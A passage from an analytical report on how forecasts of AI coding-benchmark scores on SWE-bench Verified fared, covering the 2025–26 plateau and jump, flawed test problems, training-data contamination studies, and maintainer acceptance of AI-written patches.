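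The table leaves out forecasts from the last few months before a deadline, which were easier to get right. The starting score for the February 2025 rows, 64.6%, is approximate. In the last row, the forecast date is the median that the market's prices imply, assuming an even spread of probability over 2027. The result for Apollo Research's simple scaffold comes from mini-SWE-agent, which is probably a better scaffold, so the true error there was smaller.

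Amodei, the survey's median respondent, the cash traders and Apollo Research all expected roughly one and a half times the progress that took place, measured in log-odds. Measured from o3's score, the survey's median respondent expected twice the actual progress. The Harvard team expected about two and a half times the actual progress. *AI 2027* forecast progress between two and six times too fast, depending on the starting point, but its error in percentage points was smaller than the Harvard team's because its forecast covered only five months.

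The last column is the least reliable because six of the seven delays depend heavily on the timing of one model. All six end on the day Anthropic published its figure for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published the same figure in December, the survey's median would have been 6 points too low and would now be an example of forecasters underestimating AI.

### How the errors changed over time

There are few usable forecasts from before November 2024. The LessWrong reader's bet that an agent would solve 80% of SWE-bench within six months was about 60 points too high, if the full benchmark is the right measure. The final Metaculus forecast for the full benchmark was 1.5 points too high, but people could update their forecasts until late in the year.

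Eleven of the twelve forecasts in the table date from November 2024 to April 2025, and seven of those were too fast. The two Metaculus groups were among the four exceptions, with forecasts at most 4 points too low. They had nine members in total, compared with 378 respondents to the survey's question. Apollo Research's simple-scaffold forecast was the only one of the eleven that was much too slow. The Metaculus forecast on 75% was too slow only if leaderboard results or parallel attempts are counted.

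By October 2025, the two Manifold markets on the year's best score were still about 2 and 4.5 points too high. But in December, when the record was 80.9%, Manifold traders' forecast was too slow, with a median date for 95% that was about nine months late. The personal web page that projected 98% by mid-2027 was probably too slow as well. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter recalled thinking that the benchmark would clearly saturate well below 100% and not being sure that 93.9% was possible. The commenter called the new score "a huge discontinuous jump".

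Forecasters seem to have assumed that the recent pace of progress would continue. Their forecasts were too high after the steep rise of late 2024 and too low after the flat months around the end of 2025. The evidence for the later period is thin, since the December market had only five traders, but extrapolation from recent progress explains the record better than a constant bias in either direction.

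For most of the forecasts in the table, including the best known ones, scores did not reach the predicted level before the predicted date. They did so for the simple scaffold and, on the little evidence there is, for forecasts from the end of 2025. By June 2026 scores on Verified had passed every level in the table, but that is weak evidence that the forecasts were too slow, because scores would eventually pass almost any forecast below the ceiling.

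### Do forecasters lag behind AI in general?

The strongest evidence that forecasts generally lag behind progress comes from a forecasting tournament that did not involve SWE-bench. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had settled by mid-2025.

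Three of the AI questions were about the best accuracy by June 2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively. The superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

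None of these probabilities is very small, but if the three outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 2%, which would be strong evidence of bias. Because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores, the outcomes are still evidence of bias, but weaker evidence than three independent misses would be.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a more recent report from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts and superforecasters surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026 expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. This also suggests that the earlier forecasts were too low, but it does not prove it, since the new ones could be wrong and the survey began two weeks after the Mythos Preview result. During 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members started out far more bullish, moved its dates for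 advanced AI later, so the two groups were moving towards each other.

Who answers a question seems to matter a lot. On the Metaculus copy of the AI 2025 survey, three to five people answered each benchmark question, and their forecasts were too low on all four questions that can be compared.

| Benchmark | Metaculus copy | AI 2025 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 14% | 40% | 40.7% |
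| OSWorld | 52.3% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% | 88% | 80.9% |

The Metaculus forecasts were generally too low, but the survey's results were mixed. Its respondents, most of whom followed AI closely and expected human-level machines soon, were nearly right on two of these benchmarks, too low on one and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were also 20 points too low on Cybench. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI progress therefore has reasonable support for cautious forecasters and for forecasts several years ahead. For one-year forecasts by people already convinced that AI is moving fast, the claim was wrong about as often as it was right, and SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was the clearest counterexample.

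### What a fair sample would need

The forecasts in the table are not a random selection. People remember Amodei's 90% and *AI 2027*'s 85% partly because the numbers were bold and the forecasters well known. A blogger who wrote "about 80%" in December 2024 would have been nearly right, but hardly anyone would look for the post now. A fair sample would have to be chosen before the results came in and include little-known forecasters. Forecasting platforms come closer because they keep a full record, but question writers choose the thresholds, and Metaculus annulled its question on 97.5%.

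Counting only settled questions about dates also makes forecasters look slower than they are until the late questions settle, because a question settles early if the score arrives early and stays open if it doesn't. In October 2025, a count of settled Metaculus questions would have included the one on 75%, where forecasters had been too slow, but left out the one on 90%, whose median date had already passed with scores still far below 90%.

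Each forecast would also need to state a starting score, a benchmark version, a rule on attempts and a full probability distribution. The distribution would keep a near miss with a wide range from counting the same as a confident error. Comparing forecasters with a simple extrapolation would also help. The survey's respondents chose the number given by a straight line in log-odds, which suggests that most of their error came from the trend.

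The main difficulty is that there are few independent results. Hundreds of people forecast SWE-bench Verified for 2025, but they were all forecasting one number, and a single model release could have reversed the direction of their errors. If forecasters are too low 70% of the time, it would take nearly 50 independent results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip at the usual level of statistical significance. At five benchmarks a year, the survey would need about ten years to collect them, and longer in practice, because one strong model tends to raise several scores at once.

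## Why scores stayed near 80 percent and then passed 90 percent

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 80.9% from November 2025 to late February 2026, and was 93.9% on 7 April. An explanation of the forecasting errors has to account for both the flat months and the jump, and many explanations account for only one. For example, a ceiling near 80% caused by faulty problems would explain the flat months but not the jump.

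The possible explanations are ordinary slowing on an S-curve, the timing of releases, faulty problems, contamination, better scaffolds, and problems that were too hard for earlier models. Several of these can be true at once, so it makes more sense to ask how much each can account for than to choose one.

### Slowing and release dates

Some slowing near 80% was to be expected. In the long-run fit from *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, the odds of solving a problem grow 5.8-fold a year, so the log-odds rise by about 0.15 a month. This adds 3.7 percentage points a month to a score of 50% but 2.3 points to a score of 80%.

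The actual slowdown was much sharper. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published results, lists five successive scores of 72.7, 74.5, 77.2, 80.9 and 81.42% over nine months. (The last is for Claude Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt; Anthropic's headline figure was 80.8%.) This is a gain of 0.5 in log-odds, while the trend would have given 1.3. The S-curve explains why scores rose by fewer points per month than in 2024, but not why the gain in log-odds, which already allows for the curve, was less than 40% of the trend.

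The jump from 80.8% to 93.9% then more than made up for the slow months. It was a gain of 1.3 in log-odds, or nearly nine months of progress at the trend rate. Extending the trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% gives about 90% in early February 2026 and 93% in early April, so the record was about ten points below the trend in February and close to it in April. Even allowing for the hindsight in the fit, the plateau looks like the exception to the trend, rather than the 93.9% score.

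The jump was sharp partly because of release timing. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day after OpenAI published its complaint that progress on the benchmark had slowed, but the public record stayed flat for six more weeks. The final version scored 93.9%. Anthropic gives no score for the early one, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have broken the record in February. Still, the period without a better model probably lasted about three months, rather than four and a half.

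Among generally available models, the record rose from 80.9% in November to 87.6% in mid-April, set by Claude Opus 4.7. This was about three quarters of the trend pace, with no large jump. These scores do not explain why Mythos Preview could solve problems that earlier models could not.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the faulty problems

A problem is invalid if a correct repair can fail its tests, or if the issue doesn't give enough information to determine the correct repair. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems are invalid. They found 85 problems that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to problems that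 only one or two of the five entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

Brand and Denain judged problems strictly because they wanted an upper bound. In one case, the issue complains about negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the problem as faulty, although a careful programmer who fixed one would probably fix the other. Their count could also be too low, because they looked for faults only among problems that most systems had failed, though those are the right problems to examine to learn what holds scores down.

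An error rate of 5 to 10% puts the ceiling at 90 to 95%, well above the plateau. Epoch AI used this range to argue that faulty problems had not stopped scores at 80%. It also reported that 87% of the problems it had run had been solved by at least one model. That figure is a lower limit on the ceiling, since new models can only add to the set of solved problems. It showed that scores could rise at least six points above 80.9%.

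Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, and no model in its runs had ever solved about 63 of them (13%). Mythos Preview later left about 30 of the full 500 unsolved, so it must have solved at least 32 or so of those 63.

### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI found far more faults. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems:

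- 49 had "narrow" tests, which demand one particular implementation. A task from the code checker pylint asks for support for type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation that the issue never mentions. A correct repair with any other function name crashes the tests.
- 26 had "wide" tests, which check things the issue doesn't ask for. One SymPy repair fixed three reported faults in a function called nthroot_mod. The benchmark shows the model only one of the three reports and tests for all of them.
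- 7 had other flaws.

If no model could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would be within 14 problems of it. Such a limit closely fits the plateau, and in February it was reasonable to believe there was one.

There were already reasons to doubt this ceiling, though. The 138 were problems that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so they include some that it solved on some of its 64 attempts. A problem that a model can sometimes solve does not lower the ceiling. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, only 51 were left, and GPT-5.2 could score at most about 90%.

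The two reviews are also hard to reconcile. Brand and Denain reviewed problems that all five leading systems had failed, where one would expect the most faults, and judged 35% of them faulty. OpenAI judged 59% faulty in a set that should have been easier. OpenAI had more reviewers and many more failed attempts to study, so it may have caught faults that Brand and Denain missed. Its reviewers probably also called a problem faulty more readily.

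The table shows how estimates of the ceiling have changed. The rows for scores give only a lower limit on the ceiling, since a later model may solve more tasks.

| Evidence | Date | Problems out of reach | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | June 2025 | 25 to 50 | 90 to 95% |
| Problems ever solved in Epoch AI's runs | early 2026 | at most 13% | at least 87% |
| OpenAI's audit, if all flawed problems are impossible | February 2026 | 82 | 83.6% |
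| The same, without the 31 that GPT-5.2 solved | February 2026 | 51 | about 90% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at most 30 | at least 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, in Vals AI's runs | September 2026 | at most 15 | at least 97.0% |

### Fifty flawed problems that a model passed

Mythos Preview left about 30 problems unsolved. Even if all of them were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed, it passed at least 51 of the 82. Claude Opus 5 left 15 unsolved in Vals AI's runs, so it passed at least 67 of the 82.

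Some of the tests may be less strict than the reviewers thought. A name like get_annotation is a plausible guess in a module about annotations, and OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with it. Other names may follow from conventions in the surrounding code. A model can also pass wide tests by being thorough. If it goes beyond what the issue asked for and rewrites nthroot_mod to be correct in every case, it may pass the tests for all three reports after reading only one.

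Over Anthropic's five trials, Mythos Preview passed the flawed problems on an average of at least 62% of attempts, and Opus 5 on at least 82%. These rates are too high to come from lucky guesses at arbitrary names, so if the models are guessing, the names must be fairly predictable.

Memory still helps models solve some problems. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that edit_only may have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions of Django, so the model had learned about the parameter in training. It may not have memorized the benchmark, or even the fix, since anyone who used Django after 2022 could know that the parameter exists. But it passed the test without working out the answer from what it was given.

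The arithmetic isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because it gives only the minimum number of the 82 problems that the models passed, not which ones. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI's reviewers were wrong, because someone who knows the project well can pass a test that is unfair to someone who sees only the issue.

The same puzzle came up with SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks flagged 200 of its 731 public problems as broken, and a separate team of engineers flagged 249. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, leaving 144 problems unsolved. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 problems flagged by the review, or at least 105 of the 249 flagged by the engineers.

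Part of the reason is that some broken problems are too easy. For 69 problems, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was low coverage, meaning the tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. Excluding these leaves 180 broken problems, and a model passed at least 36 of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. Lax tests also affect Verified, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass.

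At least a third of the jump may have come from flawed problems, where it is unclear what a pass means. Mythos Preview solved about 65 more problems than Claude Opus 4.5 and failed at most 30 of the 82 flawed ones. If Opus 4.5 passed 31 of the flawed problems, as GPT-5.2 did, and failed the other 51, then at least 20 of the 65 extra problems were flawed, or about a third. If Opus 4.5 failed all 82, the number is above 50, or about four fifths.

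### What models remember

Contamination was always likely with this benchmark because the code, the issues and the human fixes are all public. According to Brand and Denain, Django supplies nearly half of the problems, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. It is harder to establish how much contamination raises scores.

To test what models could recall about SWE-bench problems, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, human-written fix and tests for each problem, and let it question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models tested (the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced details of some fixes. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 stated the exact condition that the fix had added. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the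 new text-matching rule from the fix.

An interrogator that already knows the answer can accidentally reveal it. OpenAI had another model check for this in every strong case and reviewed its published examples by hand. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered or how much the score would drop without them. It says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, and supports this mainly with the Django example. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points to a possible strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better than they are. That motive is relevant, though OpenAI found that its own model had remembered problems too.

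An earlier paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), measured how often models could name the right file path. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports the result as up to 76% for files in the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it. The gap suggests that models were exposed to the benchmark in training. The 53% reflects how much a model can infer, since file names in a well-organised project are often predictable. *Cross-Context Verification* instead proposes having a model solve the same problem many times in separate sessions and measuring how much the solutions vary. A model that remembers the fix should keep producing the same one.

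The most thorough study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), first measured how much models recalled of the benchmark's problems. Human experts showed a model each problem's description one piece at a time, without giving it access to the code, and noted anything correct that it added. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

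They then disguised the repositories without changing what the programs do. There were four kinds of change:

1. A language model reworded the issue, and a second one checked that nothing had gone missing.
2. A translation layer gave new names to the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite everywhere the agent looks.
3. The order of functions within the relevant files changed.
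4. An agent rewrote the code near the fault in a different style, leaving the fault in place.

For the last two changes, a new version was kept only if the old tests still passed and the tests for the fault still failed. Four models used mini-SWE-agent to work on the problems, each of which had three disguised versions.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
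| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 problems | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The largest drop is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. On the full benchmark, the drops range from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

Rewording the issue alone made almost no difference. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The models also took more steps, and more than 80% of the additional steps went to navigating the code. On one Django problem, the agent took 37 steps in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times.

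Chen and colleagues conclude that high scores partly reflect memory of familiar names and layouts. Because strange names might also make code harder to read, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after the model's release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which they take to mean that the disguise doesn't make problems harder.

This check is weak because it covered only one model, which solved just 19 problems (17.27%). If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a loss of that size. Even if the conclusion is right, the study measures general familiarity with Django along with memory of particular fixes. That familiarity would count as experience in a human programmer, who would also be faster in the original repository after years of work on Django.

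The study also included no models that scored near 80%, let alone 94%. Its drops on the full benchmark were between 0.29 and 0.47 in log-odds. As a rough guide, subtracting the same amount from Mythos Preview's 93.9% gives 91 to 92%. The whole jump from Opus 4.6 was 1.3 in log-odds, so an effect of this size could explain at most about a third of it, and only if Opus 4.6 had no such advantage. Stronger models may remember more than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, so the true effect could be larger.

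### Checks on the strongest models

Developers look for memorised answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a web summary of the part of the Mythos Preview system card on this problem, describes Anthropic's method. A Claude model compares each patch with the original fix and estimates the probability that the patch came from memory. Copied comments and identical code count as evidence, but overlap that a competent programmer would produce without having seen the fix does not. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic's notes for Opus 4.7 also describe screening SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for memorised problems.

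*SWE Atlas* reports a similar comparison on its own problems. Two measures of overlap between passing solutions and the original code were 0.10 and 0.16 for Opus 4.7 and 0.08 and 0.14 for GPT-5.4, far below what copying would produce. But the paper notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. The method is weaker on Verified, because a model may need to remember only one word. A patch that uses edit_only and is otherwise original would show little overlap but still depend on memory.

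Other benchmarks better indicate whether Mythos Preview was a stronger model in general. The table uses the scores in Anthropic's system card. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model works in a command line.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.67 |
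| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 1.35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 82.0% | 0.88 |

The gain on Verified is near the top of the range but not far above the others. If it had come mainly from models remembering Verified's fixes, it would probably be much larger than the rest. The three other SWE-bench versions also use public code, though, so they could have the same problem. OpenAI found some contamination in Pro too, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

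The cleanest evidence against memorisation comes from outside programming. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The contest took place on 21 and 22 March, after the cutoff for Mythos Preview's training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. However, two of the three models that graded the proofs came from Anthropic. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent comparison, puts the model roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, with some concern about memorisation.

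Evidence from fresh problems is weaker. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* notes that the top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on Verified in early 2026, but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench, which used issues filed between 2 January and 1 March 2026. It suggests that contamination had hidden real differences between the models. That may be so, but if the SWE-rebench set was about as large as the 110 issues that Chen and colleagues took from the next month's edition, each score has a standard error of nearly five points, and a six-point spread among six models could be noise.

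### Scaffolds and hard problems

Better scaffolds drove much of the rise in 2024, but the jump in 2026 came mostly from changes in the models. In Vals AI's runs with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% and Opus 5 scored 97.0%.

Scaffolds still affected individual scores. Brand and Denain found large effects in 2025. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026 changed the scaffold, the environments and the limits on text processed. Without a figure for the improvement or a separate test of each change, nobody can tell how far Epoch AI's earlier scores understated the models' abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 also scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's Codex tool than with a command line alone.

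The remaining explanation is that the unsolved problems were hard and later models were better. OpenAI's audit gives this some support. Of the 138 problems that o3 could not reliably solve, reviewers found no serious flaw in 56, and failing those alone would have kept a model like o3 more than ten points below 100%. Vals AI's results by difficulty also fit, since Opus 4.5 failed a far larger share of the long problems than of the short ones. Real difficulty would produce this pattern. Faulty tests might too, if issue descriptions omit more details when the repair is longer, but it is not obvious that the effect would be as strong.

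The problems may also have been harder than their ratings. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the problems rated "under fifteen minutes", which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four problems is a very small sample, but these times make it less surprising that models got stuck.

Most of the jump was probably real improvement. Faulty problems made scores above 80 percent harder to reach than they should have been, but not impossible. Memorization seems likely to have helped models solve some of these problems, but the published evidence is not enough to determine how much.

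### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The test would need an older model such as Opus 4.5 and a newer one such as Opus 5, both running in the same scaffold with the same budget and several attempts per problem. It would also need OpenAI's list of the 82 flawed problems. Each model would then work on three new sets:

- **The flawed problems with repaired tests.** Engineers rewrite the tests so that any correct repair passes. If bad tests were holding the older model back, its score on these problems should rise sharply and most of its gap to the newer one should close. If it still fails them, the problems were hard for other reasons.
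- **The flawed problems with different names.** For the 49 problems with narrow tests, engineers replace the required name in the hidden tests with another that fits the project equally well. A model that infers names from the surrounding code should do about as well as before. One that remembers the fix will write the old name and fail.
- **New problems from the same 12 projects.** These must date from after both models' training, and three reviewers should screen each one as OpenAI did for Verified. If the newer model is simply better, most of its lead should survive.

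The new names are hard to choose because the original may have been the most natural one. Several developers who have not seen the fix could suggest names, and the engineers could use one suggested about as often as the original.

The new set would need only about 100 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between 81% and 94%. The problems would have to be about as hard as those in Verified, because two models that both fail most of a set are difficult to tell apart. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored only 17% on the 110 recent issues that Chen and colleagues used.

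## Does a higher solve rate mean more useful software work?

People forecast SWE-bench scores mostly to estimate how much software work AI will be able to do. *AI 2027*, for example, treated 85% on SWE-bench Verified as an early step towards agents that speed up AI research. But someone could predict the score exactly and still misjudge how much of that work AI can do, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

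Some hold that solve rates track real coding ability well enough to base forecasts on, because the model has to fix an actual user's problem in the project's own code, much as a maintainer would. Brand and Denain criticise the benchmark as narrow, but they thought saturating it would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. Engineers could then spend their time on system design and other work that the benchmark leaves out.

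Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the software vendor Tessl, argue in *Position* that the tests capture too little of what makes a change useful. They say hidden tests check only local behaviour, so a patch can pass all of them while duplicating existing code or ignoring the project's design. They also cite research on 456,000 pull requests written by AI agents, in which projects accepted 35 to 64%, well below the scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the live pull requests cover many kinds of task, and maintainers also reject many human contributions, sometimes because they don't want the change at all.

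The two camps could agree that passing patches are often unusable and still disagree about forecasting. If maintainers would accept half of passing patches, and that share stays constant, a forecaster can halve the score. The trend in scores is misleading only if the share changes as scores rise.

People who forecast AI over decades also disagree on this question. Epoch AI describes it as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone can share Lifland's expectations for benchmark scores and still agree with Erdil's dates if they think the scores are a poor proxy for progress towards human-level AI.

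### Small repairs in a few projects

According to Brand and Denain, 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The reviewers' time estimates and the size of the human fixes agree fairly well:

| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of problems | Average lines changed in the human fix |
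|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 problems | not given |

The problems also come mostly from a few projects. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn supply over 80% of them, while the five smallest supply about 8%.

Much of this follows from how the benchmark's creators chose the problems. They selected fixes that came with new tests, and those are mostly for small, isolated bugs. An engineer at a company also often has to work out what a colleague wants before writing code, but OpenAI's screening for vague issues removed most of the problems that would have tested this.

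Some issues include a suggested fix. Other researchers call this a "solution leak" and think it makes the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain disagree, because users of open-source projects often suggest fixes, and many projects ask for them in their issue templates. Their argument seems right, although a suggestion still makes the problem easier.

Claude Opus 5's 96.0% is therefore good evidence of how well it makes short, well-specified repairs in famous Python projects. It is only indirect evidence of how well it designs new features or works on a company's private code, which, unlike Django's, can't have been in its training data.

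### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Even a small repair can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In March 2026 METR published the most direct check of how often this happens. It recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three of the benchmark's 12 projects supply 95 of its 500 problems.

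METR took the AI patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI made these runs before upgrading its scaffold in February 2026, and METR notes that their scores tend to be lower than the model developers' own scores. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They reviewed 296 AI patches in all.

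The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. Those who requested changes gave a main reason: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, as they normally would, but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one, where reviewers would often insist on new tests.

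In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed SWE-bench's tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To measure this, METR had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes a corrected rate of 50%.

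After this correction, maintainers would merge the models' patches at a rate averaging 24.2 percentage points below the solve rate (standard error 2.7). The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average, so the corrected merge rate was about 32%. Maintainers would therefore reject a little over 40% of the patches that pass, which METR describes as roughly half. Without the correction, they would reject more than 60%.

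The correction is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars do not include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. Sampling alone gives that baseline a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would be about 21 points with a baseline of 61% and about 28 points with a baseline of 75%, so the main result doesn't depend much on the exact baseline.

The maintainers may have rejected nearly finished work over small matters of style. METR also ran the analysis with a lower bar, counting any passing patch that the maintainers judged to be at least 80% of the way to one they could merge. About 85% of the human fixes cleared this bar, but the models' scores were again roughly half of what the tests gave them.

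METR also converted the results into time horizons, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, of 95 problems | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
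| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Time horizons based on the tests rise steadily, while those based on the maintainers' decisions hardly rise after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These estimates are rough because nearly all the problems take less than four hours and the fitted curve often has to extend beyond the data. METR is confident that the two sets of horizons differ greatly in level, but not that they differ in trend.

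The reasons for rejection are a little more encouraging. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 but wrote clearly worse code in the maintainers' view. Two models with the same solve rate can therefore leave maintainers quite different amounts of cleanup.

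The evidence on whether the gap between the solve rate and the merge rate is stable is weak. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the solve rate, but the standard error is 5.5. With only the record-setting models, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the solve rate.

The models had one attempt and could not revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors usually do. METR does not conclude that models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompts and scaffolds could fix many of the problems. It studied part of one benchmark with one scaffold, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

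The result also depends on which maintainers took part. None came from Django, which supplies nearly half the benchmark. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. One person made all the pytest decisions, so a strict reviewer could account for part of that difference.

Still, the discount is large compared with the forecasting errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in late 2025. METR didn't test that model, but if the same discount applied, maintainers would have merged its fixes for only about 46% of issues. Someone who predicted the score exactly and took it as the share of such issues AI could resolve unaided would have been off by about 35 points, five times the survey's 7-point error in forecasting the score.

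### Lower scores than expected, and far more revenue

The median forecast in the AI 2025 survey was too high for SWE-bench Verified but too low for revenue. It put the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if benchmarks simply overstated how useful AI is, because people who expected rapid progress on benchmarks should then have overestimated revenue too.

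Epoch AI considered whether the forecasts missed because respondents confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower in a growing company. But the survey quoted annualised figures, and of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. In hindsight, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Most of the forecast error came from growth of about 4.8 times in one year.

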